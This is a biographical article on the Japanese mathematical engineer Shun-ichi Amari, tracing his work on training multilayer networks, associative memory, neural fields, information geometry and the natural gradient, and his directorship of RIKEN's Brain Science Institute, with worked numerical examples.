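# Shun-ichi Amari: a career from mathematical engineering at Tokyo to brain science at RIKEN

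## Education at Tokyo and first post at Kyushu, 1954 to 1967

Shun-ichi Amari, born in Tokyo on January 3, 1936, is a Japanese mathematical engineer who worked out an early method for training artificial neural networks and founded information geometry, the study of families of probability distributions as curved spaces. He directed the Brain Science Institute of RIKEN, Japan's national research organization, from 2003 to 2008. His career is notable largely because he reached several ideas behind present-day AI early, in some cases ten or twenty years before they were widely recognized.

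### A course for five students

Amari's degree was in mathematical engineering, the study of engineering and scientific problems of any kind through their common mathematical structure. For example, a mathematical engineer might study the similar equations that current in a power grid and goods on a rail network can obey. "The subject can be anything," Amari said in the Science Portal interview *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks*. Before working on neural networks, he himself applied topology to electrical circuits and differential geometry to the mechanics of continuous materials.

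The University of Tokyo began teaching mathematical engineering in 1951 as a course in its applied physics department. The course became half of a separate department only in 1963, according to that department's note, *東京大学工学部計数工学科*. Amari joined the course in 1956, according to his career slides, *数理工学から見たICT* ("ICT Seen from Mathematical Engineering", Amari 2020). Tokyo students spend about two years on general studies before joining a department, so he must have entered the university in 1954, which also fits his bachelor's degree in 1958.

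In the abstract of *My life has been lucky!*, a Blavatnik School of Government lecture at Oxford, Amari recalled that the course accepted only five students. It was still small when Hiroshi Konno, later president of Japan's operations research society, applied some years afterward. Konno's memoir *OR40年（1）* ("Forty Years of OR") gives the quota as eight. The lowest successful average the year before was above 82, a mark that only about the top 50 of 550 students reached. Konno got in with less than 80 because some applicants with better marks lost their nerve. He also recalls that the applied physics department was nicknamed, roughly, "the department of miscellaneous other engineering" because it took in new fields that no other department covered.

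Amari says that he learned to pursue his own research without regard to conventional frameworks by watching the professors there, who were trying to extend mathematical engineering into new areas. He does not credit them with any particular theorem or technique. He gave this account in his late eighties or later, and it flatters everyone involved, but the range of topics he took up in the following decade suggests that his training was not narrow.

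### The theses and diakoptics

Amari took his master's degree in 1960 and his doctorate in engineering in 1963. The official profile, the Kyoto Prize's *Shun-ichi Amari* (2025), confirms the doctorate and its field. The titles of his theses are probable but unconfirmed. Biographical listings give *Topological and Information-Theoretical Foundation of Diakoptics and Codiakoptics* for the master's thesis and *Diakoptics of Information Spaces* for the doctoral one, but they cite no library or university record. In the 2020 slides, Amari describes his degree thesis as a "geometric theory of communication" that won a paper prize from Japan's society of electronics and communication engineers, though he may have been describing its content rather than quoting its title.

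The engineer Gabriel Kron introduced diakoptics to reduce the computation that large interconnected power networks required. Aitchison (1983), in *Diakoptics or tearing*, gives it a purely mathematical form, in which a large system of linear equations is solved by splitting it into smaller ones, solving those, and combining their solutions.

A circuit with two junctions is enough to show the steps. Junction A connects to ground through a 1-ohm resistor, and a source feeds 3 amperes into A. Junction B also connects to ground through a 1-ohm resistor but has no source. A third 1-ohm resistor links A to B.

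1. Cut the link. A now stands at 3 volts and B at 0.
2. Put back an unknown current *i* flowing from A to B. It lowers A to 3 − *i* volts and raises B to *i* volts.
3. The voltage across the link must equal its resistance times its current, so (3 − *i*) − *i* = *i*, which gives *i* = 1.

The junctions are therefore at 2 volts and 1 volt. The method has no advantage with only two junctions. For two regional grids of a thousand junctions each, connected by a few lines, the engineer solves each grid separately and then solves a small set of equations for the connecting lines.

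This was a natural subject for a Tokyo student at the time. Masao Iri, a few years ahead of Amari in applied physics, had used modern algebra and topology to build a general theory of networks. According to *伊理氏の“松永賞”受彰を記念して*, a tribute marking his Matsunaga Prize, Iri went from a Tokyo doctorate to a post at Kyushu University in 1960 and returned to Tokyo in October 1962. Amari made the same move to Kyushu in 1963.

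### Kyushu and the perceptron

Amari was an associate professor in Kyushu University's engineering faculty from 1963 to 1967. The perceptron, a learning machine devised by the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, was just beginning to attract attention there. It was a layered network of artificial neurons in which only the last layer learned. Rosenblatt (1958) had presented it as a hypothetical nervous system that would illustrate properties of intelligent systems in general, without committing to the anatomy of any particular animal, and this abstraction suited a mathematical engineer. Amari gathered young researchers, mostly trained in mathematics, into an informal group to study the perceptron, and he calls this work his first research directly related to AI.

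The usual perceptron had three layers. The input layer took in signals, the hidden layer (which Amari calls the intermediate layer in interviews) transformed them through fixed random connections, and the output layer made the decision. Each neuron multiplied each of its inputs by a number called a weight, added up the results, and switched on if the sum passed a threshold. When the machine gave a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusted only the weights leading into the output layer.

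A random hidden layer can in principle support any classification if it is large enough, as Amari notes in the 2020 slides. But it may need a very large number of neurons if useful ones arise only by chance. A learning rule for the hidden layer would let the network form the few it needs.

In *History and Development of AI, Future Society and Civilization*, Amari (2025) attributes researchers' failure to find a good way to train the hidden layer to their use of the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, whose output is either 0 or 1. To correct a hidden weight, one needs to know whether raising it slightly would make the final answer better or worse. With an on/off neuron, a slight increase almost always makes no difference, because the weighted sum of its inputs stays on the same side of the threshold. At the threshold, the output jumps. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford also had trouble with several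 adaptive layers and turned to signal processing instead.

The Kyushu circle replaced the switch-like neuron with what Amari calls an analog neuron, whose output varies continuously. A small change in a hidden weight then slightly changes the hidden neuron's output, which slightly changes the final answer. Differentiation gives the size and direction of that change for every weight in the network.

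The following example of one such correction uses a logistic neuron, which turns any sum *s* into a number between 0 and 1 by the formula 1/(1 + e^−*s*). Other smooth functions would also work.

- The input is 1 and the hidden weight is 0.5, so the sum is 0.5 and the hidden neuron's output is 0.622.
- The output weight is 2, so the network's answer is 1.245. The target is 1, which leaves an error of 0.245.
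- Take half the squared error as the quantity to reduce. Its slope with respect to the hidden weight is the error (0.245), times the output weight (2), times the slope of the logistic curve at that point (0.235), times the input (1). That comes to 0.115.
- At a learning rate of 1, subtract 0.115 from the hidden weight. It falls from 0.5 to 0.385, and the answer falls from 1.245 to 1.190.

This keeps the output weight fixed to isolate the hidden weight's effect. If both weights change in the same step, the answer drops to about 1.10.

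If an on/off neuron with its threshold at 0 is used instead, the sum of 0.5 switches it on, its output is 1, and the network's answer is 2. The error is larger than before, but the neuron's slope is zero, so the product is zero and the hidden weight does not change. Even lowering the weight to 0.385 by hand would leave the neuron on and the answer at 2.

### Stochastic gradient descent and the 1967 paper

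Stochastic gradient descent applies such corrections after each example, without first averaging over the whole collection. The general technique is older than the perceptron. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published it in 1951 as stochastic approximation, a way of finding an unknown value from noisy measurements through small corrective steps. The simplest case is estimating an average. With readings of 4, 6 and 5, the estimate starts at 4, moves halfway toward 6 to reach 5, then moves a third of the way toward the last reading, which leaves it at 5, the true average. The method doesn't need to store earlier readings, which was a large part of its attraction for learning machines, as a later Kyushu paper, *Some Applications of Stochastic Approximation Method* (Fukamichi, 1970), points out.

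Amari's contribution was to apply this to pattern classifiers in "A theory of adaptive pattern classifiers", published in *IEEE Transactions on Electronic Computers* in 1967. Most of the paper concerns linear classifiers, not the hidden layers that readers of his interviews may expect. A linear classifier separates two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The existing perceptron theorem guaranteed success only if such a line could separate the classes perfectly. When the classes overlap, the perceptron rule never stops adjusting the line, because there is always another mistake to correct.

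For linear classifiers, Amari let the penalty for a mistake depend on how far the pattern lies from the dividing line. He proved that if the average penalty has a single minimum, the weights converge to the best possible ones, even when the classes overlap. He also analyzed the speed and accuracy of this convergence and found that faster learning is less accurate.

The averaging example shows why. Suppose an estimator always moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each new reading, and the true average suddenly jumps by 10. After five readings, the expected error is down to 0.3 if the fraction is one half, but is still 5.9 if it is one tenth. Once both estimators have caught up, however, the fast one fluctuates more. The variance of its estimate is a third of the variance of a single reading, compared with about a twentieth for the slow one. Amari also worked out how a classifier behaves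 while the distribution of patterns changes.

Amari generalized the procedure to any decision function with adjustable parameters, including functions made of several linear pieces. A network with trainable hidden neurons is one such function. The same update rule applies to it, but is not generally guaranteed to reach the best weights, because the error of a multilayer network can have several minima and gradient descent may stop in a poor one. The paper proves convergence for the linear case and proposes a method for the rest, so "framework" seems an accurate word in the Kyoto Prize citation, which credits the paper with "establishing a foundational framework for machine learning".

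The Soviet control theorist Yakov Tsypkin had also been working on gradient-based learning for nonlinear systems, and Amari's 2020 slides list Tsypkin's work of 1966 beside his own of 1966 and 1967. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber considers Tsypkin's work the earlier, but his *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) credits Amari with proposing that stochastic gradient descent train all the layers of a deep network together, from scratch. Schmidhuber distinguishes this from backpropagation, which became famous in 1986 and which he regards as generally more efficient. Backpropagation calculates the slopes by working backward from the output and reusing the terms that the calculations for different weights share. In the example above, the error of 0.245 enters the correction of both weights, so it needs to be computed only once. This saves little computation with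 two weights, but it makes training practical when a network has millions.

### The Saito simulation

Amari also had the method tested on a computer, which had only just become available to him. The network separated two classes of patterns that no linear classifier can separate. Schmidhuber writes that Amari did this work with his student H. Saito, and that the network had five layers, two of them modifiable. In his 2025 essay, Amari describes the simulation in the first person and does not mention Saito.

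The results came out in Japanese, in Amari's book *Information Theory II: Geometrical Theory of Information* (Kyoritsu, 1968). Slides from a talk fifty years later, Amari (2018), in *脳、心、人工*, reproduce the formula of the network:

*f*(**x**) = *v*₁ max(**w**₁·**x**, **w**₂·**x**) + *v*₂ min(**w**₃·**x**, **w**₄·**x**)

Here **x** is the input pattern, and each **w** is a set of weights that yields one weighted sum. The network takes the larger of two such sums and the smaller of two others, multiplies these by the weights *v*₁ and *v*₂, and adds them. If the patterns were points in a plane, with a constant as a third input, the network had 14 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by later standards.

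With hand-picked weights, this arrangement can separate two classes that no straight line can. One class consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The weights *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both 1, **w**₁ is (1, 1), **w**₂ is (−1, −1), **w**₃ is (1, −1) and **w**₄ is (−1, 1). For the point (1, 1), the larger of the first two sums is 2 and the smaller of the other two is 0, so *f* is 2. For (1, −1), the values are 0 and −2, so *f* is −2. Likewise, *f* is 2 for (−1, −1) and −2 for (−1, 1), so its sign gives the class.

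In the simulation, the network had to find suitable weights by gradient descent. Taking a maximum allows this, unlike using an on/off neuron, because a small change in the larger sum changes the maximum by the same amount. Each example therefore corrects the weights that produced the larger sum for that example. The minimum works the same way with the smaller sum.

Amari believes this was the world's first simulation of deep learning, but whether it was depends on the definition. In 1965 in Ukraine, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had published a working method for networks with many hidden layers, but they trained the layers one after another. Amari's claim looks sound for networks whose layers learn together by stochastic gradient descent, and Schmidhuber's chronology supports it. Researchers abroad would not have looked for such a result in a Japanese textbook on information theory.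 Amari had left Kyushu by the time the book appeared, and its title page gives his affiliation as the University of Tokyo.

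## The University of Tokyo years, 1967 to 1996: neural networks and information geometry

Amari returned to the University of Tokyo in 1967 as an associate professor of engineering. According to the Kyoto Prize profile, he became a full professor in 1981 and professor emeritus in 1996. He worked in the Department of Mathematical Engineering and Instrumentation Physics, which had grown out of the course he took as a student. In the 1970s he worked mostly on the mathematics of neural networks. Around 1980 he turned increasingly to information geometry, but he continued to work on neural networks.

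### Why he kept working on neural networks

Interest in neural networks collapsed in the United States and Europe around 1970. Amari continued his own work, partly, he writes, because Japanese research budgets had been so small from the start that there was nothing left to cut, so researchers went on with whatever they found interesting. This explains how he was able to continue better than it explains why he chose the subject.

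Masao Ito, a physiologist at the University of Tokyo, probably mattered more. He was known for discovering long-term depression in the cerebellum, a lasting weakening of the connections between neurons. Ito led the creation of a large brain research group in Japan, and Amari told Science Portal that he joined because the organizers wanted theorists. In an article for a journal issue in Ito's memory, Amari credits him with seeing early that brain research needed information science as well as biology. The group gave Amari experimenters to talk to at a time when theorists elsewhere were losing their audience. Another theorist in Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima, was building models of the visual system at the laboratories of the broadcaster NHK.

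Amari's slides for a talk to Japan's engineering academy, *AIの歴史、現状、未来文明の展望* (2026), list his work on the dynamics of random networks (1971) and associative memory (1972), and his theories of neural fields (1977) and of how cells come to detect particular features (1977).

### Random networks

No one could write down the wiring of a real brain, so Amari asked how much one could predict without it. In *Characteristics of Random Nets of Analog Neuron-Like Elements* (1972), he derived equations for the overall activity of a randomly connected network from just two statistical quantities, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking individual molecules.

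He showed that a random network with a statistically symmetric structure has either one stable level of activity or two. In a much simplified version, the average activity *x* lies between 0 and 1, and its next value is the logistic function of 8*x* − 4, where 8 is how strongly the neurons excite each other and 4 is their threshold. If *x* starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.31, 0.18 and 0.07 and settles near 0.02, but if it starts at 0.6, it rises to about 0.98. With weaker excitation, say 2*x* − 1, the activity settles at 0.5 from any starting point.

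A network with two stable levels can act as a simple memory because it stays on after a brief input switches it on. Networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations can also oscillate, as Amari reported in 1971 and Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan reported in 1972. In a 1974 review, Amari called the general method statistical neurodynamics.

### Associative memory

An associative memory is a network that recovers a stored pattern from a partial or damaged version of it. People also seem to recall things from related content, as when a few notes bring back a whole tune. A computer instead stores each item at an address and uses the address to retrieve it.

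Amari set out his theory of such networks in *Learning Patterns and Pattern Sequences by Self-Organizing Nets of Threshold Elements* (1972). A network stores a pattern as a stable state, which the units keep once they reach it. In a network of four units, for example, each unit has a value of 1 or −1. It takes the sign of the sum of the other units' values, weighted by its connections to them.

To store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), the network sets the connection between any two units to the product of their values in the pattern, and no unit connects to itself. Units 1 and 2 then have a connection of 1, as do units 3 and 4, and the other four connections are −1. The network then starts from (1, 1, −1, 1), in which the fourth value is wrong.

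- Unit 4 receives (−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −3, so it changes to −1.
- Units 1 and 2 each receive 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so they stay at 1.
- Unit 3 receives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so it stays at −1.

One update has restored the pattern. The totals are now 3, 3, −3 and −3, so the units stop changing. But if the network starts from (1, −1, −1, 1), where two values are wrong, all four units flip at every update and the network never settles.

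To store several patterns, one adds up the products for all of them. The patterns then interfere with each other, and much of Amari's paper is about when a network can hold many patterns and how well it can recall them despite noise.

The network can also recall a sequence if the connection to unit *i* from unit *j* is the value of unit *i* in the next pattern times the value of unit *j* in the current one. Suppose that (1, −1, 1, −1) should follow (1, 1, −1, −1), and that units may now have connections to themselves. The connections into unit 2 are −1 times the current pattern, or (−1, −1, 1, 1). When the network is in the first pattern, unit 2 receives −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4 and switches to −1, its value in the second pattern. The other three units take their values in the second pattern in the same way. If (1, −1, −1, 1) is added as a third pattern and linked back to the first, the network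 will cycle through all three. The links do not interfere here because any two of these patterns agree in two places and disagree in two, so the unwanted contributions cancel.

A companion paper, *Pattern Learning by Self-Organizing Nets of Threshold Elements* (1972), adds a condition under which the network forms a representative pattern from a set of examples. Suppose six units learn from three copies of a pattern, each with a different unit wrong, and never from the correct pattern. If the connections are the sums of the products from the three copies, the correct pattern is still a stable state, and each flawed copy turns into it in one update.

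Amari says that Kaoru Nakano, also in Japan, proposed an associative memory, the associatron, before he did. The companion paper offers its results as a theoretical basis for the associatron, among other machines. Amari's contribution was therefore mainly the mathematics of when recall works, along with the treatment of sequences. The American physicist John Hopfield's better-known 1982 model has the same basic form.

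### Neural fields and a sabbatical in Massachusetts

Neurons in the cortex are so numerous that one can treat them as a continuous sheet, or neural field, and ask what patterns of activity can form on it. Amari did this in *Dynamics of Pattern Formation in Lateral-Inhibition Type Neural Fields* (1977), which he wrote on sabbatical at the Center for Systems Neuroscience of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. For a field along a line, his equation is:

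τ ∂*u*(*x*, *t*)/∂*t* = −*u*(*x*, *t*) + ∫ *w*(*x* − *y*) *f*[*u*(*y*, *t*)] d*y* + *h* + *s*(*x*, *t*)

Here *u* is the average electrical potential of the neurons at place *x*, and τ sets how fast it changes. The function *f* is 1 where the potential is above a threshold of zero and 0 elsewhere, so the integral adds up the influence of all active places. The weight *w* depends only on distance and is positive for near neighbors and negative or zero farther away. The term *h* is the background level, and *s* is any input that varies from place to place.

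Nearby excitation combined with wider inhibition can hold a patch of activity at a fixed width. Suppose each unit of length of active neurons adds 3 to the input of any neuron within distance 1 and subtracts 1 from the input of any neuron at a distance from 1 to 5, and the background input is −1.5. A neuron at the edge of a patch 2.5 units wide receives 3 from the nearest unit of length and −1.5 from the rest. With the background, its total input is zero, which is the threshold, so the edge doesn't move. If the patch widens to 3, the edge receives 3 − 2 = 1, which is not enough to overcome the background, and the patch shrinks. If it narrows to 2, the edge receives 2 and the patch grows.

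A patch 0.5 units wide also balances, since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, but that balance is unstable. A slightly narrower patch dies out, and a slightly wider one grows to 2.5 units. A brief stimulus that is wide enough therefore creates a patch that outlasts it.

Amari proved that a single-layer field behaves in one of five ways:

- All activity dies out.
- The whole field becomes active.
- Activity spreads without limit if it starts wide enough, and otherwise dies out.
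- Activity forms a patch of fixed width if it starts wide enough, and otherwise dies out.
- Activity forms a repeating pattern across the field.

Changing the background level can switch the same field from one kind of behavior to another. Amari also found that under a weak, uneven input, a patch moves toward stronger input and stops at a peak, but passes over peaks narrower than itself. Two patches merge if they are close, repel each other at a moderate distance, and do not affect each other if they are far apart. With a second layer of inhibitory neurons, the field can also produce oscillations and traveling waves.

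Amari used the on/off function for *f* because it reduces a difficult equation to the motion of two edges, and he argued that smoother functions give qualitatively the same results. Restricting the model to a line is a more serious simplification, because the cortex is a sheet, where the edge of a patch is a curve that can bend in many ways. Three decades later, mathematicians still understood the two-dimensional case much less well.

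At Amherst, Amari also worked with Michael Arbib, a brain theorist, on competition and cooperation in neural networks. Arbib had proposed these as a common mechanism in models of quite different brain functions, and Amari wanted his field theory to supply the mathematics. Back in Japan, he and Takeuchi analyzed a model of how a field learns a topological map, in which, for example, neighboring points of the retina connect to neighboring points in the brain. *Heaviside World*, a later book chapter on neural fields, attributes the model to David Willshaw and Christoph von der Malsburg.

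### Information geometry

Amari's work on information geometry, his other main subject of the Tokyo years, began in 1958, when he was a master's student. At a seminar on Solomon Kullback's book about information theory and statistics, Sigeiti Moriguti suggested to him that one could measure distances between probability distributions. The following year, Amari found that the normal distributions, or bell curves, form a space of constant negative curvature, one that curves like a saddle at every point. He thought the structure was beautiful, but he did not yet know what use it had, and he did not publish the result.

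Amari gave his answer in *Differential Geometry of Curved Exponential Families* (1982), which starts by treating each distribution in a family as a point and its parameters as coordinates. A normal distribution has two parameters, its mean and its spread, so the normal distributions form a two-dimensional surface. The possible biases of a coin form a line with one coordinate, *p*, the chance of heads.

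Differences in the coordinates are a poor measure of distance. Moving *p* from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the number of heads one should expect, while moving it from 0.50 to 0.51 hardly matters. Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, corrects for this. It measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible outcomes respond to a small change in the parameter. One takes the slope of the logarithm of each outcome's probability, squares it, and averages over the outcomes:

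- For heads, the slope is 1/*p*, and heads occurs with probability *p*.
- For tails, the slope is −1/(1 − *p*), and tails occurs with probability 1 − *p*.
- The average of the squares is 1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*), which equals 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)].

The Fisher information is about 101 at *p* = 0.01 and 4 at *p* = 0.50. The length of a small step is the change in *p* times the square root of the Fisher information. Adding up these small steps gives a length of 0.083 from *p* = 0.01 to 0.02 and 0.020 from *p* = 0.50 to 0.51, so the first interval is about four times as long.

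In 1,000 coin tosses, raising the probability of heads by one percentage point adds 10 heads on average. When the expected count is 10 or 20, chance typically shifts it by 3 or 4, so an extra 10 stands out. When the expected count is around 500, chance typically shifts it by about 16, so an extra 10 is easy to miss.

Amari's theory uses two kinds of straight line between probability distributions, since distance alone does not determine which lines count as straight. Suppose one three-color spinner has probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and another has (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The midpoint of the mixture line between them is the average of their probabilities, (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). The midpoint of the exponential line is found by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiating, and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which gives about (0.425, 0.425, 0.150).

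In geometry, a connection is a rule for carrying a direction from one point to the next without turning it, and a straight line is a path that keeps its direction under that rule. The exponential and mixture lines each have their own connection. Under either connection alone, the lengths of arrows and the angles between them can change as they move. Fisher information defines a product of two arrows that combines their lengths and the angle between them. The connections are dual because this product stays the same when one arrow moves by the exponential connection and the other by the mixture connection.

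Amari used this geometry to study how estimates lose information. An estimate reduces a sample to a few numbers, which usually discards some information about the parameters. For estimators that are optimal to a first approximation, he split the remaining loss into two nonnegative parts. One comes from the curvature of the statistical model under the exponential connection, and no choice of estimator can reduce it. The other comes from the curvature of the estimator under the mixture connection. This second part is zero for maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, so maximum likelihood loses the least information. Bradley Efron had found the link between curvature and information loss in 1975 for models with one parameter, and Amari extended it to models with several.

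It seems fair to call Amari the founder of information geometry if that means building the discipline, but not if it means having the first idea. C. R. Rao had proposed Fisher information as a measure of distance in 1945. In 1972 the Soviet mathematician Nikolai Chentsov proved that it is essentially the only such measure that respects the structure of statistics, and he had also defined the family of connections to which Amari's two belong. Philip Dawid pointed out in 1975 that Efron was using the exponential connection implicitly. Amari acknowledged all of them and wrote that his results were "not necessarily completely new". In *Half a century of information geometry, part 1*, the introduction to a special issue partly in honor of Amari's 88th birthday, Matsuzoe (2023) credited Chentsov's book with laying the foundation. Amari connected these ideas, showed statisticians a use for them,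 and gave the field its name.

### Hiroshi Nagaoka and the book

Hiroshi Nagaoka was Amari's most important collaborator in this work. In 1982 they wrote a technical report for the University of Tokyo, *Differential geometry of smooth families of probability distributions*, which worked out the general theory of dual connections. It circulated as a report, and mathematicians cited it as one. *Dual connections and affine geometry* (Kurose, 1990), for example, lists it by its departmental number. Amari's 2024 memoir has a column on "Hiroshi Nagaoka's phantom paper", which is probably this one.

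One of its results is a version of Pythagoras's theorem for probability distributions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, here in bits. Suppose two coins both land heads with probability 0.7, and each of the other three outcomes has probability 0.1. Each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, and the two tend to land the same way. This distribution can be compared with that of two independent coins with the same 80 percent bias, and with that of two independent fair coins.

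- From the actual coins to the independent biased coins, the divergence is 0.087.
- From the independent biased coins to the fair coins, it is 0.556.
- From the actual coins directly to the fair coins, it is 0.643, the sum of the other two.

The divergences add like the squares of the two shorter sides of a right triangle, because a mixture line joins the first pair of distributions, an exponential line joins the second, and the two lines meet at a right angle. Here the theorem separates the effect of the coins' tendency to agree (0.087) from the effect of their bias (0.556).

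Amari and Nagaoka later wrote the field's standard textbook, which Iwanami Shoten published in Japanese in 1993. The American Mathematical Society published an expanded English edition, *Methods of Information Geometry*, in 2000. By then Amari had also developed the natural gradient method, which uses Fisher information to improve the training of neural networks.

### Other students and colleagues

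In the early 1980s, Masayuki Kumon worked with Amari to extend information geometry from estimation to hypothesis tests and confidence intervals. Kenjiro Maginu and Amari published a statistical theory of recall in associative memories in 1988. They tracked the noise from the other stored patterns through successive updates to show how damaged a starting pattern can be before recall fails. In 1994, Amari, Noboru Murata and Shuji Yoshizawa proposed the network information criterion, a rule for deciding how many hidden neurons a network should have. More neurons always allow a closer fit to the training examples, but beyond some point they make the network worse on new ones.

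NII's *AMARI Shun-ichi*, an entry in Japan's database of research grants, lists 28 projects and 85 co-researchers, including Ito, Nakano, Maginu, Murata and Yoshizawa, but does not identify which of them had been students. From 1990 to 1993 Amari led a project at Tokyo on the higher functions of the brain that combined theory with experiments. He had also led an earlier project, from 1985 to 1987, on environmental statistics, which included how to estimate air pollution across a region from measurements of nitrogen oxides at scattered points.

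Amari devotes one column of his memoir to Mitsuo Kawato, who studies how the brain controls movement, and Kazuyuki Aihara, who works on chaos in neural networks. He describes the two younger researchers as having gone beyond him.

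## RIKEN and after, 1994 to the present

In October 1994, while still a professor at Tokyo, Amari began running a research group at RIKEN. He went on to hold a series of posts there, most of them at its Brain Science Institute (BSI):

- 1994 to 2000: group director, first of the Brain Information Processing Group in RIKEN's Frontier Research Program and then of the Brain-Style Information Systems Research Group at BSI
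- 2000 to 2003: deputy director of BSI
- April 2003 to March 2008: director of BSI
- 2008 to 2018: senior advisor, and from 2009 to 2017 also team leader for mathematical neuroscience
- Since 2018: honorary science advisor to RIKEN

The Kyoto Prize profile dates his change of groups to 1997, and RIKEN dates it to 1999. The earlier date fits the opening of the Brain Science Institute in October 1997, but his first group may have continued for a while under the old program. Wikipedia still lists deputy director as his current post, which is more than twenty years out of date.

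### Blind source separation

Two microphones in a room each pick up the same two speakers, but at different volumes. Blind source separation recovers the two voices from the recordings alone, without information about how the room mixed them.

Suppose each voice is a signal that is 1 or −1 at random, independently of the other. The first microphone records the first voice plus half of the second, and the second records the second voice plus half of the first. When both voices are 1, both microphones record 1.5. When the first voice is 1 and the second is −1, they record 0.5 and −0.5. Anyone who knew the proportions could recover the first voice at three quarters of its volume by subtracting half of the second recording from the first, which leaves 0.75 in both cases.

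A blind method has to find the right fraction by itself. Its clue is that the two speakers have nothing to do with each other, so the separated signals should be independent. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one signal reveals about another:

- Between the raw recordings it is 2 bits, because either recording determines the other exactly.
- Between their sum and their difference it is 1 bit. These two signals are uncorrelated, but whenever the sum is 3 or −3, the difference is 0.
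- Between each recording minus half of the other it is 0.

Removing correlation is therefore not enough. In "A new learning algorithm for blind signal separation" (1995), Amari, Andrzej Cichocki and Howard Yang searched for the combination with the least mutual information. Cichocki, a Polish engineer, worked with Amari at RIKEN for many years. Their algorithm keeps a table of weights **W** that turns the recordings **x** into outputs **y** = **Wx**, and after each sample it makes the change

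**W** ← **W** + η [**I** − *f*(**y**)**y**ᵀ] **W**

Here η is the learning rate, **I** is the identity matrix, and *f* is a function applied to each output separately. The matrix *f*(**y**)**y**ᵀ contains the product of each transformed output with every original output. If the outputs are independent and average zero, the products of different outputs also average zero over time, and the weights settle. The function must be nonlinear because with a linear one the weights could settle as soon as the outputs were uncorrelated, even if they were not independent.

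The last **W** in the formula is new. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski published a similar rule in the same year, but theirs followed the ordinary gradient and had to invert the table of weights at every step. Amari's correction to the gradient cancels the inverse. It also makes the speed of learning independent of how thoroughly the room mixes the voices, apart from the effect of the starting point. Jean-François Cardoso in France reached the same correction independently.

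Methods of this kind cannot recover the original volumes or determine which voice was first. They also fail if more than one source follows a bell curve, since mixtures of such sources can be independent without being separated. Neuroscientists use blind source separation to remove eye blinks from recordings of brain waves, among other things.

### The natural gradient

The correction was a special case of the natural gradient, which Amari set out in general form in "Natural gradient works efficiently in learning" (1998). The method multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information:

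θ ← θ − η *F*⁻¹ ∇*L*

Here θ stands for the parameters, *L* for the error, ∇*L* for its gradient and *F* for the Fisher information. With a single parameter, this means dividing the gradient by *F*.

In the earlier coin example, the Fisher information was 4 when the chance of heads was 0.5 and about 101 when it was 0.01. Suppose the slope of the error is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. Ordinary gradient descent then lowers the chance by 0.01 in both cases. Going from 0.50 to 0.49 hardly matters, but going from 0.01 to 0 means heads can never come up. The natural gradient lowers the chance from 0.50 to 0.4975 in the first case and from 0.01 to 0.0099 in the second, where the step is about 25 times smaller.

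The natural gradient also depends much less on how a programmer describes the model. A program might store the logarithm of the odds instead of the chance of heads. At a chance of 0.5, the same ordinary step then changes the chance by only about 0.0006, a sixteenth as much as before. The natural gradient changes it by about 0.0025 with either description.

Amari proved that a learner that uses each example once and then discards it can, given enough examples and a suitably shrinking learning rate, become as accurate as the best method that keeps them all. For the coin, if the error is the negative logarithm of the probability of each toss, the natural gradient moves the estimated probability of heads toward 1 after heads and toward 0 after tails. The learning rate is the fraction of the remaining distance it moves. If that fraction is one half for the second toss, one third for the third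 and so on, the estimate is the proportion of heads so far.

He also expected the method to help with plateaus, long stretches of training in which a network's error barely falls. One cause is two hidden neurons having nearly the same weights, so that shifting influence from one to the other hardly changes the network's output. The Fisher information is close to zero for such shifts, and dividing by it lengthens the step. In 2000, Amari, Hyeyoung Park and Kenji Fukumizu developed a version that estimates the inverse of the Fisher information matrix during training, and it worked well in their simulations.

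The drawback of the natural gradient is the amount of computation it requires. A network with a million weights has a Fisher information matrix with a trillion entries, and large models now have far more weights than that. Engineers therefore use approximations, such as the one James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015, which treats each layer separately. The widely used method Adam gives each weight its own step size and is at most distantly related to the natural gradient.

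### Directing the Brain Science Institute, 2003 to 2008

RIKEN opened its Brain Science Institute (BSI) to study how the brain works and what goes wrong in brain diseases. The institute had more than 450 researchers, according to a notice for summer students (RIKEN BSI, 2003). They worked in three areas: Understanding the Brain, Protecting the Brain and Creating the Brain. A fourth, Nurturing the Brain, was being added. Amari's group belonged to Creating the Brain, which covered theory, computing and robotics. The founding director was Masao Ito, the physiologist whose research group Amari had joined in his Tokyo years.

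Most of the evidence about Amari's time as director comes from an advisory council of outside scientists, some of whom knew him well. Michael Arbib, his collaborator at Amherst, and David Willshaw, whose model of brain maps Amari had analyzed, both sat on the council in 2004 and 2006. The council's reports give no budget figures, but they are specific about the institute's organization and include criticism of Amari's own field.

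Amari took over as BSI stopped growing. The council noted that the budget was leveling off just as RIKEN became an independent administrative institution (RIKEN BSI, 2004). By the council's next visit, in January 2006, the budget was falling. Amari had responded by giving laboratories a basic amount plus supplements, according to the council's report (RIKEN BSI, 2006). He could use the supplements to reward good work and to encourage scientists to collaborate or apply for outside grants. This addressed the council's 2004 complaint that the funding system gave scientists little reason to work together.

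The council liked the system but found that it had made people anxious, and it urged Amari to be as open as possible about how he decided. Most outside grants went to groups of researchers, and some laboratory heads also feared that their partners would think RIKEN scientists were well funded and needed only a small share of the money.

Staff turnover was the other hard question. BSI scientists had no tenure and worked on rolling five-year contracts, which left it unclear whether most of them would ever have to leave. Amari asked the council for advice. Its members thought five years with one renewal should be normal, to open up places for younger people, but they disagreed about whether to give a few leaders tenure.

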